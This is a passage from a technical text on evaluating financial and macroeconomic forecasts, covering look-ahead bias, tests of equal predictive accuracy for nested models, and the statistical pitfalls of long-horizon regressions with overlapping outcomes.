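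The length of the estimation window is one of those settings, and Inoue and Rossi built tests for it. The well-known exchange-rate studies they list used windows of 42 to 216 observations and usually reported results for only one length. That length may be a lucky one picked from many, or it may miss a relationship that shows up at another. Inoue and Rossi's tests compare accuracy at every window length in a range, which they recommend setting at 15 to 85 percent of the sample. The tests then use either the largest value of the comparison or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. For nested models, the theory covers one-period forecasts, but in simulations the tests also worked well at four and eight periods except in small samples. When Inoue and Rossi applied the tests to exchange rates, they found much stronger evidence for economic models, in several cases because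 the models beat the no-change forecast with short windows.

### Information that arrives too early

A replay can respect every date in the procedure and still use information that nobody had.

Data revisions are the most common reason a replay is unfair. Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP for years after the first release, so today's number for a quarter in 1990 differs from the one a forecaster saw in 1990. A replay that uses today's figures gives the forecaster better measurements than existed then. To avoid this, the replay can use an archive that keeps each release as the agency first published it.

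Publication delays are easier to handle. Welch and Goyal wait an extra month before using inflation in their monthly regressions, because each month's figure is published the following month. They start using a company's year-end book value in March, and use the older figure in January and February.

Some predictors are themselves estimates, and then the researcher has to re-estimate the predictor at each origin as well as its slope. The consumption-wealth ratio, which Lettau and Ludvigson introduced in 2001, is the clearest example. It measures how far consumption is from its usual relationship with wealth and income:

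ratio(t) = c(t) − βa·a(t) − βy·y(t)

Here c, a and y are aggregate consumption, wealth and income. In theory, households that expect high returns consume more than is usual for their wealth and income. Lettau and Ludvigson estimated the coefficients βa and βy in a single regression on the full sample, assuming that investors already know them, and updated only the slope of the return forecast over time. Welch and Goyal repeated the replay with βa and βy also estimated only on past data. The table gives out-of-sample R², adjusted for the number of coefficients, on annual data from 1945 to 2005.

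| Source of βa and βy | One-year returns, whole test period | One-year returns, last 30 years | Five-year returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full sample | 16.78% | 7.60% | 30.35% |
| Past data only | −4.33% | −12.39% | 9.10% |

A predictor that does worse than the historical average at a one-year horizon beats it by a wide margin when it uses the full-sample coefficients. This can happen, for example, because share prices are a large part of wealth. If prices crash after the origin, wealth at the origin looks unusually high in the full-sample regression, so the ratio there is low and the forecast is correctly pessimistic.

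Peeking at later data may not explain the whole difference, because coefficients estimated on twenty or thirty years of data are noisy and the full-sample values are probably closer to the true ones. The one-year result therefore shows that an investor could not have used the ratio profitably in this form, but the relationship may still exist. At five years the ratio still beats the average without using later data, although Welch and Goyal hesitate to endorse it on so few observations.

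The last kind of leak is a choice made after seeing the results. To avoid it, Clark and McCracken choose the number of lags in each model using only the observations before the first forecast. But no replay can undo the choice of predictor. If a replay starts in 1965 and uses a variable that economists first proposed in 2001, it gives the 1965 forecaster an idea that became popular partly because it fits the data after 1965.

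### A benchmark that improves with the horizon

A fair replay can still mislead if the score has no benchmark. *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the returns of 14 US stocks with a combination of a neural network and decision trees. Its directional accuracy, the share of forecasts with the right sign, rises from 57.0 percent at 30 trading days to 97.6 percent at 365. As a benchmark, the paper also scores a forecast that always predicts a positive return.

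| Horizon (trading days) | Model, right sign | Always positive, right sign | Model's R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% | −0.041 |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −0.107 |
| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% | −0.208 |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.214 |

The model gets the sign right less often than the constant forecast at every horizon, and its R² gets worse as its directional accuracy improves.

Directional accuracy rises with the horizon even when nothing is predictable, as long as the average return is positive. The average return grows in proportion to the horizon, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. If yearly premiums were independent and normal, with the mean of 4.85 percent and standard deviation of 17.79 percent given above, they would be positive in 61 percent of one-year periods, 73 percent of five-year periods and 81 percent of ten-year periods. The stocks in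 the study did even better because the sample starts in 2010 and covers a long rise in the market. The 14 companies were also large and well known when the study chose them, which favors stocks that had done well.

The study also shows how machine-learning work can break the t − h rule. Mostafa and colleagues split each stock's history once, in date order, into 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing. They mention no gap between the blocks. January 2010 to June 2016 contains roughly 1,600 trading days, so the validation and test blocks each last about 240 days. Without a gap, the 365-day return that starts on the last training day would run through the whole validation block and about 120 days into the test block. Dropping the last 365 days of training data would prevent this. Any such leak should have helped the model, but it still lost to the constant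 forecast.

### Tests of equal accuracy

After computing the errors, the researcher needs to know whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The table lists four common tests and their values for the four forecasts in the invented data, where the regression line scored −0.23 against the historical average. In the table, f1 and e1 are the benchmark's forecast and error, f2 and e2 are the model's, and P is the number of forecasts.

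| Test | Statistic | Invented data | Suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diebold-Mariano | average of e1² − e2², divided by its standard error | −0.37 | forecasts from separate sources, or models of which neither nests the other |
| MSE-F | P·(MSFE1 − MSFE2)/MSFE2 | −0.74 | nested models, with simulated critical values |
| Clark-West | average of e1² − e2² + (f1 − f2)², divided by its standard error | 1.58 | nested models at short horizons |
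| Encompassing (ENC-F) | P·(average of e1·(e1 − e2))/MSFE2 | 5.00 | nested models, to find out whether the predictor adds information |

The Diebold-Mariano test, the most direct, treats the differences in squared error between two forecasts as a sample and tests whether their mean is zero. Errors in forecasts h periods ahead are correlated for up to h − 1 periods, so the standard error has to allow for this. The usual correction can fail in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is often negative at multi-period horizons, in which case the standard error can't be computed. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, adds that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that there are simpler full-sample methods for comparing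 models.

McCracken's MSE-F scales the difference in MSFE by the model's own MSFE. It has the same sign as the out-of-sample R² and needs no standard error.

The encompassing test checks whether mixing a second forecast into the first improves it. If it doesn't, the first forecast encompasses the second. In the invented data, the mixture with the smallest squared error puts 47 percent of the weight on the line and 53 percent on the historical average. Choosing those weights requires hindsight, but even a plain average of the two forecasts has an out-of-sample R² of +0.71. The line lost to the benchmark on its own, but it still contained useful information because its errors were often in the opposite direction from the benchmark's.

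### Why nested models need special critical values

As the previous section showed, a useless predictor makes forecasts worse on average, because its estimated coefficient adds noise. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show where the noise enters by rewriting the difference in squared errors:

e1² − e2² = −2·e1·(f1 − f2) − (f1 − f2)²

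If the predictor is useless, the benchmark's error is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive. A model that adds a useless predictor should therefore forecast less accurately than the benchmark on average, and a test whose null hypothesis is equal accuracy is biased against the larger model.

The Clark-West test adds the second term back. The researcher computes e1² − e2² + (f1 − f2)² for each forecast, regresses it on a constant and compares the t-statistic with 1.282 for a 10 percent test or 1.645 for a 5 percent test. In the invented data the statistic is 1.58, which is significant at the 10 percent level, although four forecasts are far too few for the approximation to be reliable. The line passes despite its negative out-of-sample R², which can happen when a test of population-level accuracy compares nested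 models. The adjusted difference equals 2·e1·(e1 − e2), so the Clark-West test is a form of encompassing test.

Nested models have a second problem. If the predictor is useless, both models make identical forecasts at the true coefficients, so the difference in their squared errors is zero at every date and has no variance. In a real sample, the difference comes only from estimation noise. The average difference and its standard error both shrink toward zero as the sample grows, and their ratio does not converge to a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken show that for one-period forecasts with errors of constant variance, the distribution depends on the number of extra predictors and on the ratio of the number of forecasts to the number of initial observations. At longer horizons it generally also depends on the correlations in the data, so no single table of critical values covers every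 case.

Their simulations were modeled on US output growth and the term spread, each with 100 quarters of initial data and 40 forecasts. With normal critical values, a 10 percent Diebold-Mariano test rejected a true tie about 4 percent of the time at one and two quarters ahead and 16.1 percent of the time at twelve. The t-statistic version of the encompassing test rejected more often, and its rejection rate also rose with the horizon, so the normal critical values that work well for the Clark-West test one period ahead are too lenient several years ahead. Across 48 simulation designs, Clark and West found a median one-period rejection rate of about 8 percent for a 10 percent test, compared with less than 1 percent without their adjustment.

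When comparing nested models, normal critical values are safe for the Diebold-Mariano test only if the number of forecasts is less than about a tenth of the number of initial observations. Five years of forecasts would need about fifty years of earlier data.

Two models can share some predictors without either model containing the other. They too make identical forecasts if all the unshared predictors are useless. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, so the researcher doesn't need to determine beforehand whether the forecasts are identical.

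Another approach changes the hypothesis. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, set out two ways to do inference, one following West and the other following Giacomini and White. In Giacomini and White's version, the rolling window stays the same length however much data arrives, so estimation error never disappears and the two forecasts never become identical. The test then compares forecasts as a real forecaster would make them. Inoue and Rossi give the simplest case, which compares a constant forecast of zero with a rolling average of R observations. The two are equally accurate when the squared true mean equals σ²/R, the break-even condition from the previous section.

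For horizons of several years, a bootstrap is the practical way to get critical values. Welch and Goyal fit one equation in which the outcome doesn't depend on the predictor and another in which the predictor depends on its own previous value. They draw the errors of the two equations in pairs, which preserves the link between them, and build 10,000 artificial histories. Running the replay on each history shows how large the test statistic gets when the predictor is useless. In simulations by Clark and McCracken, bootstrap critical values kept the false rejection rates of the MSE-F and Diebold-Mariano tests close to the intended 10 percent at all horizons up to twelve quarters.

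The bootstrap corrects only for the steps that the researcher repeats on the artificial data. If the researcher tried twenty start dates on the real history and kept the best, they have to try the same twenty on each artificial history and keep the best for that history.

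## Why fit rises with the horizon when outcomes overlap

A predictor that explains 5 percent of the variation in next year's stock return often explains 15 or 20 percent of the variation in the return over the next five years. *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns* (Fama and French, 1988) found this pattern for the dividend yield, the ratio of dividends to share prices. When a predictor moves slowly, R², the share of variation it explains, rises automatically with the horizon, even if the predictor is useless. The pattern therefore doesn't show that returns are easier to predict over several years than over one, as many researchers concluded.

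### What a slow-moving predictor does to R²

Suppose the one-year relationship is the predictive regression with slope β, and the predictor follows a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Each year it keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from its average and receives a new shock. Measuring both variables as deviations from their averages, the two equations are:

y(t+1) = β·x(t) + u(t+1)

x(t+1) = ρ·x(t) + v(t+1)

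The forecast for the first year is β·x(t). The predictor should then have shrunk to ρ·x(t), so the forecast for the second year is βρ·x(t), for the third βρ²·x(t), and so on. Adding up h years gives the slope of an h-year regression:

β(h) = β·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(h−1)) = β·(1 − ρ^h)/(1 − ρ)

R² is the variance of the predictable part divided by the variance of the outcome. The predictable part has variance β(h)²·σx². If yearly outcomes are close to serially uncorrelated, the variance of their h-year sum is about h times the variance of one year. Therefore

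R²(h) ≈ R²(1) · [(1 − ρ^h)/(1 − ρ)]² / h

The table applies the formula to a one-year R² of 5 percent.

| Horizon (years) | Slope as a multiple of β, ρ = 0.9 | R², ρ = 0.9 | R², ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 4.10 | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 6.51 | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 8.78 | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 9.85 | 12.1% | 0.5% |

At first a persistent predictor barely changes from year to year, so the predictable part of the return grows almost in proportion to the horizon h, and its variance almost in proportion to h². The variance of the whole return grows only in proportion to h. R² therefore rises until the predictor has lost most of its initial deviation from its mean, and then falls. The peak comes at about twelve years for ρ = 0.9 and at two years for ρ = 0.5.

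Everything in the table is calculated from the one-year R² and ρ. The twenty-year row requires no data on twenty-year returns, so the rise from 5 to 21 percent contains no information beyond the one-year relationship.

Returns can be serially uncorrelated even when their predictable part is very persistent. Fama and French explain that when investors demand a higher return, prices fall at once and then recover through the higher returns that follow. The immediate fall hides the persistence of expected returns. They estimate that, on average, the later price increases just offset the initial decline.

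### The same pattern from a useless predictor

The formula assumes that β is nonzero. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, worked out how the slope estimates at different horizons are related when β is zero and returns are unpredictable. They then checked the theory with 100,000 simulated histories of 75 years each. They gave the simulated predictor the persistence of the US dividend yield, 0.953 a year, and the same correlation with returns as in the data.

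In theory, the estimates from one-year and two-year regressions have a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.988. The one-year estimate's correlation with the five-year estimate is 0.945, and with the ten-year estimate it is still above 0.87. Running the regression at five horizons therefore adds little independent evidence to running it at one.

Suppose the dividend yield happened to be high at the end of 1994 and the market soared in 1995. This coincidence affects one observation in the one-year regression, but in the five-year regression the 1995 return is part of five outcomes, which start at the end of each year from 1990 to 1994. Since the dividend yield moves slowly, it was probably high on all five dates. The coincidence then counts about five times, and the estimated slope is about five times as large.

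For a useless predictor, the expected h-year estimate, given the one-year estimate, is (1 − ρ^h)/(1 − ρ) times the one-year estimate. This is the multiple from the previous section, and the R² follows the same formula. The next table compares the formula with the simulations and with actual US returns and dividend yields from 1926 to 2004. Each entry is the value at that horizon divided by the value at one year.

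| Horizon (years) | Slope, formula | Slope, useless predictor (simulated) | Slope, US data | R², formula | R², useless predictor (simulated) | R², US data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.73 | 2.88 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 3.59 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 3.77 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 4.32 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.61 | 4.02 |

In the US data, R² rises from 5.2 percent at one year to 20.8 percent at five, and a useless predictor with a one-year R² of 5.2 percent would typically show about the same rise. The slopes rise or fall steadily across all five horizons in 66 percent of the simulated histories, compared with less than 2 percent for five unrelated numbers. Most of this steady ordering comes from the predictor's persistence, ρ. When Boudoukh and colleagues reduced ρ to 0.5, the share fell to 20 percent, and with no persistence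 it was 6 percent.

They take the match between the data and the simulations as evidence that even the one-year results are due to chance. That goes too far, because a real relationship with an AR(1) predictor produces the same ratios, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Both explanations imply the same pattern across horizons, so the longer horizons add no evidence for either beyond the one-year results.

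### How many ten-year outcomes fifty years contain

The 41 overlapping ten-year outcomes in fifty years of data carry more information than the five separate ones, but how much more depends on the predictor. If returns are unpredictable, the variance formula of Boudoukh and colleagues implies that T years of overlapping data estimate the slope as precisely as the following number of separate outcomes:

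effective number = T·h / [h + 2·((h − 1)ρ + (h − 2)ρ² + … + ρ^(h−1))]

For fifty years of data, this gives:

| Horizon (years) | Separate outcomes | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.9 | Effective number, ρ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 22.5 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 19.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

For a predictor with ρ = 0.9, the 41 overlapping ten-year returns carry about as much information as seven separate ones. Starting a new outcome each year adds information only if the predictor has changed in the meantime. The ten-year returns from 1990 and from 1991 share nine years, and if the dividend yield is nearly the same at both dates, the second observation almost repeats the first. Monthly or daily data would add little, since the predictor moves even less over a month. With seven effective outcomes instead of five, the break-even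 R² from the section on estimation error falls from 17 percent to about 13 percent.

The shortage also limits a historical replay, which has to divide the same fifty years between estimation and testing. If the first forecast comes at the end of year 20, the forecaster has 11 overlapping pairs to estimate from, covering two separate ten-year periods. The forecaster then makes 21 forecasts, whose outcomes cover three separate periods. A crash in year 35 would affect ten of those outcomes, so a single event could decide whether the predictor beats its benchmark. The longer replay described earlier, with 62 forecasts of returns between 1955 and 2025, contains seven separate ten-year periods.

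### Standard errors that are too small

The ordinary least squares standard error assumes independent observations. With ten-year outcomes, the errors in adjacent years share nine years of shocks, so this standard error is too small and the t-statistic too large. Hjalmarsson (2006), in *Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions*, showed that dividing the ordinary t-statistic by the square root of the horizon corrects for the overlap, exactly in large samples. The table applies this correction to eighty years of data, using the R² values calculated above for ρ = 0.9.

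| Horizon (years) | Overlapping outcomes | R² | Ordinary t-statistic | Divided by √h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 5.0% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 76 | 16.8% | 3.86 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 71 | 21.2% | 4.31 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 61 | 19.3% | 3.76 | 0.84 |

The uncorrected statistic makes the evidence look twice as strong at ten years as at one, while the corrected one falls as the horizon grows. Dividing by √h is slightly too strict for ρ = 0.9. At ten years, the variance formula gives a divisor of 2.7 instead of 3.2, so the t-statistic is 1.60, still below the one-year value. In an earlier version of the paper, *New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions*, Hjalmarsson also found that when returns are predictable, long-horizon estimates approach the true slope more slowly than short-horizon estimates.

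Most applied work uses other corrections, which estimate the correlation between errors from the data. The Hansen-Hodrick method gives full weight to the covariances between all errors whose outcomes overlap, which can produce the negative variances described earlier. The Newey-West method avoids this by giving less weight to covariances between errors that are further apart, but it undercounts the real correlation that overlap creates at those distances.

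Suppose a researcher uses overlapping five-period returns to test whether the average return differs from zero, and one-period returns are independent with variance σ². The covariance between two five-period returns that start k periods apart is (5 − k)σ², for k up to 5. The variance of a five-period return plus twice the covariances at lags 1 to 4 is 25σ². Newey-West with five lags multiplies those covariances by 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6, which reduces the sum to 18.3σ². This shortfall makes the t-statistic too high by a factor of √(25/18.3) = 1.17.

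*Cross-Market Alpha* (2026), a study of short-term trading signals in US stocks, reports the same factor for five-day returns and 1.21 for 21-day returns. The factor approaches 1.22 at very long horizons. Among the 75 signals with a one-day t-statistic above one in absolute value, the median t-statistic was 1.34 times as large at 21 days. Most of that increase comes from the method rather than the signals.

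That calculation assumes the researcher knows the covariances. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from a handful of separate outcomes, and the estimates are poor. In *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns* (1992), Hodrick used simulations to show that the Hansen-Hodrick procedure is biased at long horizons and that the alternatives he tested did better.

One way to avoid overlapping outcomes is to reverse the regression, so that a one-year return is regressed on the sum of the last three values of the predictor rather than a three-year return on today's value. The original regression pairs the predictor at the end of 2000 with returns in 2001, 2002 and 2003. The reversed one pairs the 2003 return with the predictor at the end of 2000, 2001 and 2002. Both measure how returns vary with the predictor one, two and three years earlier, so if the variables are stationary, the two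 covariances are equal and a test of whether one is zero also tests the other. The reversed regression needs no correction for overlap because its outcomes are single-year returns. Wei and Wright (2009) apply the same idea to confidence intervals in *Confidence Intervals for Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions via Reverse Regressions*.

Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, found that the slope of the reversed regression is more biased than that of the ordinary overlapping regression at every horizon and level of persistence they studied. At sixty months, its bias is about 25 percent larger for a predictor with monthly persistence of 0.99 and about twice as large for one with 0.90.

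### A slope that is too large

The bias in the slope, which Stambaugh described in 1999, is a separate problem from the standard error and also affects one-year regressions. It arises when shocks to the predictor are correlated with shocks to the outcome, as they are for any ratio that includes the share price. When prices jump, the return is high and the dividend yield falls, so the two shocks have opposite signs.

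The bias begins with the estimate of ρ. In a short sample, least squares makes a persistent variable look less persistent than it is, because it measures deviations from the sample's own average, and any series crosses its own average at some point. The estimate of ρ is too low by about (1 + 3ρ)/T. Whenever chance makes ρ look too low, the correlated shocks push the slope the other way:

expected bias of the one-period slope = −[(1 + 3ρ)/T] · cov(u,v)/var(v)

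With negatively correlated shocks the bias is positive, so a useless valuation ratio appears to predict returns with the sign that theory leads researchers to expect. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson extended the formula to overlapping h-period regressions, assuming that returns are unpredictable:

expected bias of the h-period slope = −(1/T)·[h(1 + ρ) + 2ρ(1 − ρ^h)/(1 − ρ)] · cov(u,v)/var(v)

At h = 1, the bias in the estimated slope is the one Stambaugh derived. The bias keeps rising as h grows, whereas the true slope of a real predictor levels off. Surprisingly, the bias is up to 20 percent larger with overlapping outcomes than with non-overlapping ones.

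For the simulated dividend yield above, with 75 years of data, the formula gives a bias of 0.048 at one year and 0.230 at five years. The average estimates in the simulations, where the true slopes are zero, were 0.055 and 0.235. The slopes in the actual data were 0.131 and 0.521, so a useless predictor would on average produce a slope more than two fifths as large as the measured one at both horizons.

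R² also has a large upward bias at long horizons. In simulations by Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, a useless predictor with monthly persistence of 0.95 had an average R² of 29.6 percent for five-year returns in 25 years of data. The average fell to 14.7 percent with 50 years of data and 7.3 percent with 100. When they gave the predictor real predictive power, at three strengths chosen to match what researchers find, the average with 25 years of data rose only to between 31.6 and 34.7 percent. An R² of 30 percent at a five-year horizon is therefore almost no help in judging whether the predictor works.

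They then corrected the slopes of six valuation ratios on US data from 1968 to 2017. The results for the dividend-price ratio follow.

| Horizon | Slope | t-statistic | Slope after correction | t-statistic after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.074 | 1.54 | −0.004 | −0.08 |
| 3 years | 0.203 | 1.44 | −0.030 | −0.23 |
| 5 years | 0.354 | 1.54 | −0.034 | −0.15 |

The correction removes the whole effect, but it subtracts the bias that would exist if returns were unpredictable. If the dividend-price ratio does predict returns, the bias is smaller. In the simulations with 50 years of data, it was 18 to 36 percent smaller at the five-year horizon, so the full correction subtracts too much.

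The correction also depends on the assumed relationship between the shocks. Returns tend to anticipate later earnings, which changes the bias of the earnings-price ratio. The ratio's five-year slope is 0.140 without a correction, −0.006 with the standard one, and 0.152 with one that allows for this anticipation. Even the last estimate isn't statistically significant. Whether the estimated earnings-price effect disappears therefore depends on a modeling choice that few readers would notice.

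### Simulated critical values and robust tests

A researcher who doubts the standard formulas can get critical values from simulated data, as in the bootstraps described earlier. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (Carvalho, 2026) does this for horizons of one to twelve months. The predictor measures how quickly the groups of large US companies whose shares move together are changing. The outcome is the log variance of their returns over twelve months, and the regression includes two past values of that variance. The standard errors are Newey-West with twelve lags.

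For each of 1,000 artificial histories, Carvalho generated the outcome from its own past and rebuilt the predictor from resampled shocks, using the same three-month averaging as in the real series. As in Welch and Goyal's bootstrap, he drew the shocks to the two variables in pairs. This keeps the correlation that causes Stambaugh's bias but removes any link between the predictor and later variance. The 95 percent critical values ranged from 2.13 at twelve months to 2.73 at two months, compared with the textbook 1.96.

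The stricter thresholds changed no result in this study, because the t-statistics were above both thresholds from one to ten months and below both at eleven and twelve. The study is also a mild test, because the predictor has a monthly persistence of only about 0.72 and its shocks are almost uncorrelated with those to the outcome. A dividend yield and a five-year horizon would be a harder test in both respects.

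Carvalho also describes why it is a mistake to resample shocks in blocks of consecutive months. Blocks preserve more of the structure of the data, but if the predictor really does lead the outcome, each block carries that lead into the artificial histories, which are supposed to have none. This made the critical values so large that nothing was significant.

Some newer tests avoid simulation. Pitarakis (2025), in *Serial-Dependence and Persistence Robust Inference in Predictive Regressions*, starts from the usual comparison of squared residuals with and without the predictor. When the predictor is persistent, the distribution of that comparison depends on ρ, which researchers can't estimate accurately enough. Pitarakis multiplies the squared residuals of the model without the predictor by random weights that average one. The weights add noise of known form, which in large samples outweighs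 the part that depends on ρ, so the test statistic follows a standard chi-square distribution however persistent the predictor is. The test also needs no correction for serial correlation in the errors, provided the predictor is persistent or its shocks are unrelated to the outcome's. Adding up results from several independent sets of weights can increase the test's power.

Ibragimov, Kim and Skrobotov (2025), in *Robust Cauchy-Based Methods for Predictive Regressions*, discard most of the information in the predictor on purpose. Their slope estimate uses only its sign:

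slope = (sum of sign(x(t−1))·y(t)) / (sum of |x(t−1)|)

Because the sign is always 1 or −1, long swings and extreme values in the predictor cannot distort the test. One version divides the sample into a few consecutive blocks, computes the statistic for each and runs an ordinary t-test on the block results, which also protects against volatility that changes over time. But the test has lower power. The block version cannot reliably detect a relationship with a predictor whose ρ is very close to one, however long the sample. A regression with a constant also requires differencing the data first, which lowers power further. In an application to stock returns, the dividend-price ratio predicts returns and the earnings-price ratio does not.

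These tests make the one-period evidence more trustworthy by removing the false positives that persistence creates, but they don't add independent outcomes at long horizons.

### When long horizons do add information

Defenders of long-horizon regressions can accept all of this arithmetic. If the one-year relationship is real, so is the large R² at five years, which shows how much the relationship matters to a five-year investor. A relationship with a one-year R² of only 5 percent implies that expected returns vary a great deal over longer periods. On this view, the long-horizon regression helps interpret the short-horizon result and is not meant as separate proof.

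The economist John Cochrane makes a stronger case. His argument starts from an accounting relationship. A share's return comes from its dividends and the change in its price, so a high dividend yield today must be followed by some combination of high returns, slow dividend growth and a yield that stays high. In logarithms, and with the yield at its average historical level of around 4 percent, the slopes of next year's return and next year's dividend growth on today's yield satisfy approximately

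return slope = 1 − 0.96·ρ + dividend-growth slope

With ρ = 0.953, the first two terms come to about 0.085. If the yield did not predict returns, the dividend-growth slope would have to be about −0.085, and a dividend yield 10 percent above normal would be followed by dividend growth nearly one percentage point lower. No such link appears in the data. Cochrane finds that if returns were unpredictable, there would be only about a 1 to 2 percent chance of seeing so little predictability in dividend growth, but about a 20 percent chance of seeing a return slope as large as the estimated one. Tests on long-run returns and long-run dividend growth also give probabilities of about 1 to 2 percent.

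The long-run tests are stronger because they use the estimate of ρ as well as the slope. By Stambaugh's mechanism, samples that produce a large return slope by chance usually also produce a low estimate of ρ. A large slope and a high ρ therefore rarely occur together if returns are unpredictable, and the long-run slope is large only when both occur. The extra strength comes from the dividend data and the accounting relationship, not from more years of returns. It depends on the yield eventually returning to a stable average and on dividend growth being as hard to predict as it appears.

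Boudoukh and colleagues describe another case in which long horizons help. A useless predictor produces slopes that grow with the horizon in a known way, so slopes that depart from this pattern are evidence that the predictor is not useless, even if none of them is large. Boudoukh and colleagues measure the departure with a joint test. The more persistent a useless predictor is, the more closely its slopes should follow the pattern, so a smaller departure is enough to reject the hypothesis that the predictor is useless.

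They ran the test on ten predictors of US stock returns between 1926 and 2004. The dividend yield had a joint p-value of 0.18, despite its five-year R² of 20.8 percent. The short-term interest rate had lower R² values but a p-value of 0.08, because its slopes rose less steadily than its persistence implied. With simulated critical values, it was no longer even marginally significant. Only two predictors were clearly significant: the net payout yield, which adds share buybacks to dividends and subtracts new share issues, with a p-value of 0.00, and the share of equity in companies' new financing, with a p-value of 0.01. Neither predictor's slopes rose steadily with the horizon.

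Long-horizon regressions can detect effects that the one-year equation and an AR(1) miss, such as those that take several years to appear. If those two equations are correct, Boudoukh and colleagues advise estimating them directly and calculating the long-horizon slope from β and ρ. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson found that this calculated slope is less biased than the slope from an overlapping regression at every horizon, although the advantage is small when ρ is close to one. If the equations are wrong, more data won't correct the calculated slope.

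## Direct and iterated forecasts: how each is built and how each goes wrong

A direct forecast comes from a model estimated for the target horizon, such as a regression of ten-year returns on the predictor. An iterated forecast comes from a one-period model applied repeatedly until it reaches that horizon. For ten-year returns, this means calculating the slope from the one-year slope β and the predictor's persistence ρ, as Boudoukh and colleagues advise when the one-year equations are correct. With a correct one-period model and unlimited data, the two methods agree. In real samples, iterated forecasts usually have less estimation error, but they suffer more when the one-period model is wrong.

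### Forecasting a series from its own past

An autoregression forecasts a series from its own recent values, or lags. With one lag, it is the AR(1) of the previous section, here with a constant:

y(t+1) = a + b·y(t) + e(t+1)

An iterated forecast for h periods ahead takes four steps.

1. Regress each value on the value one period earlier, using all the data up to the forecast origin t.
2. Put y(t) into the fitted equation to get a forecast for t+1.
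3. Put that forecast into the same equation, in place of y(t), to get a forecast for t+2.
4. Repeat until the forecast reaches t+h.

A direct forecast takes two.

1. Regress each value on the value h periods earlier, using the pairs whose outcomes have happened by t.
2. Put y(t) into the fitted equation to get the forecast for t+h.

Suppose the one-period regression gives a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the series has a mean of 2, and its current value is 6. The iterated forecasts for the next three periods are 4, 3 and 2.5. Each step halves the distance from the mean, so the distance at three periods is 0.5³, or 0.125, of the original. A direct three-period regression estimates that fraction from the data and might give 0.2 or 0.05.

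With two lags, the iterated forecast for t+2 uses the forecast for t+1 and the actual value at t. Iterated forecasts for t+3 and later use only earlier forecasts.

The iterated method uses one regression for all horizons, while the direct method uses a separate one for each. For an h-period forecast, the iterated regression also uses more recent data, because its newest predictor value comes from one period before the forecast origin instead of h periods before.

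If the outcome is a total, such as growth over two years, the iterated forecaster adds up the forecasts for each period, and the direct forecaster regresses the total on current and past values. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, point out that running a separate direct regression for each period and adding up the forecasts gives exactly the same result as one regression for the total, if the data are the same.

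### Adding an outside predictor

Now let the outcome depend on another variable x as well as on its own past:

y(t+1) = a + b·x(t) + c·y(t) + e(t+1)

The forecaster knows x(t), so the forecast for t+1 is straightforward. The forecast for t+2 needs x(t+1), which nobody knows at t. The iterated forecaster therefore needs a second equation to forecast the predictor:

x(t+1) = d + ρ·x(t) + v(t+1)

Substituting one equation into the other, and leaving out the constants, gives the two-period forecast:

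b·(ρ + c)·x(t) + c²·y(t)

To forecast growth eight quarters ahead from the term spread, the iterated forecaster must also forecast the term spread for each of the next seven quarters. The direct forecaster regresses growth y(t+8) on the term spread x(t) and current growth y(t), and so needs no forecasts of the term spread.

Iterated forecasts usually come from a vector autoregression (VAR), a system of equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. With two variables and twelve lags of each, a VAR has 50 coefficients, and a direct regression has 25 for each horizon. With ten predictors plus the outcome, and four lags of each, the VAR has 495 coefficients and the direct regression has 45 for each horizon. A mistake in any of the VAR's equations can affect the forecast of the outcome. If the term spread equation has the spread returning to its average too quickly,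 the growth forecast will understate the spread's effect, even if the growth equation is correct.

### When the direct forecast wins

Suppose the true process skips a period:

y(t) = 0.5·y(t−2) + e(t)

If the noise e has variance σ², the variance of y is σ²/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33σ². A forecaster who doesn't know the process uses one lag to forecast two periods ahead.

Neighboring values of this series are uncorrelated, because the odd-numbered and even-numbered periods form two separate series. With plenty of data, the one-period regression therefore gives a coefficient of zero. Iterating it gives 0² = 0, so the two-period forecast is the mean, and its MSFE equals the variance of y.

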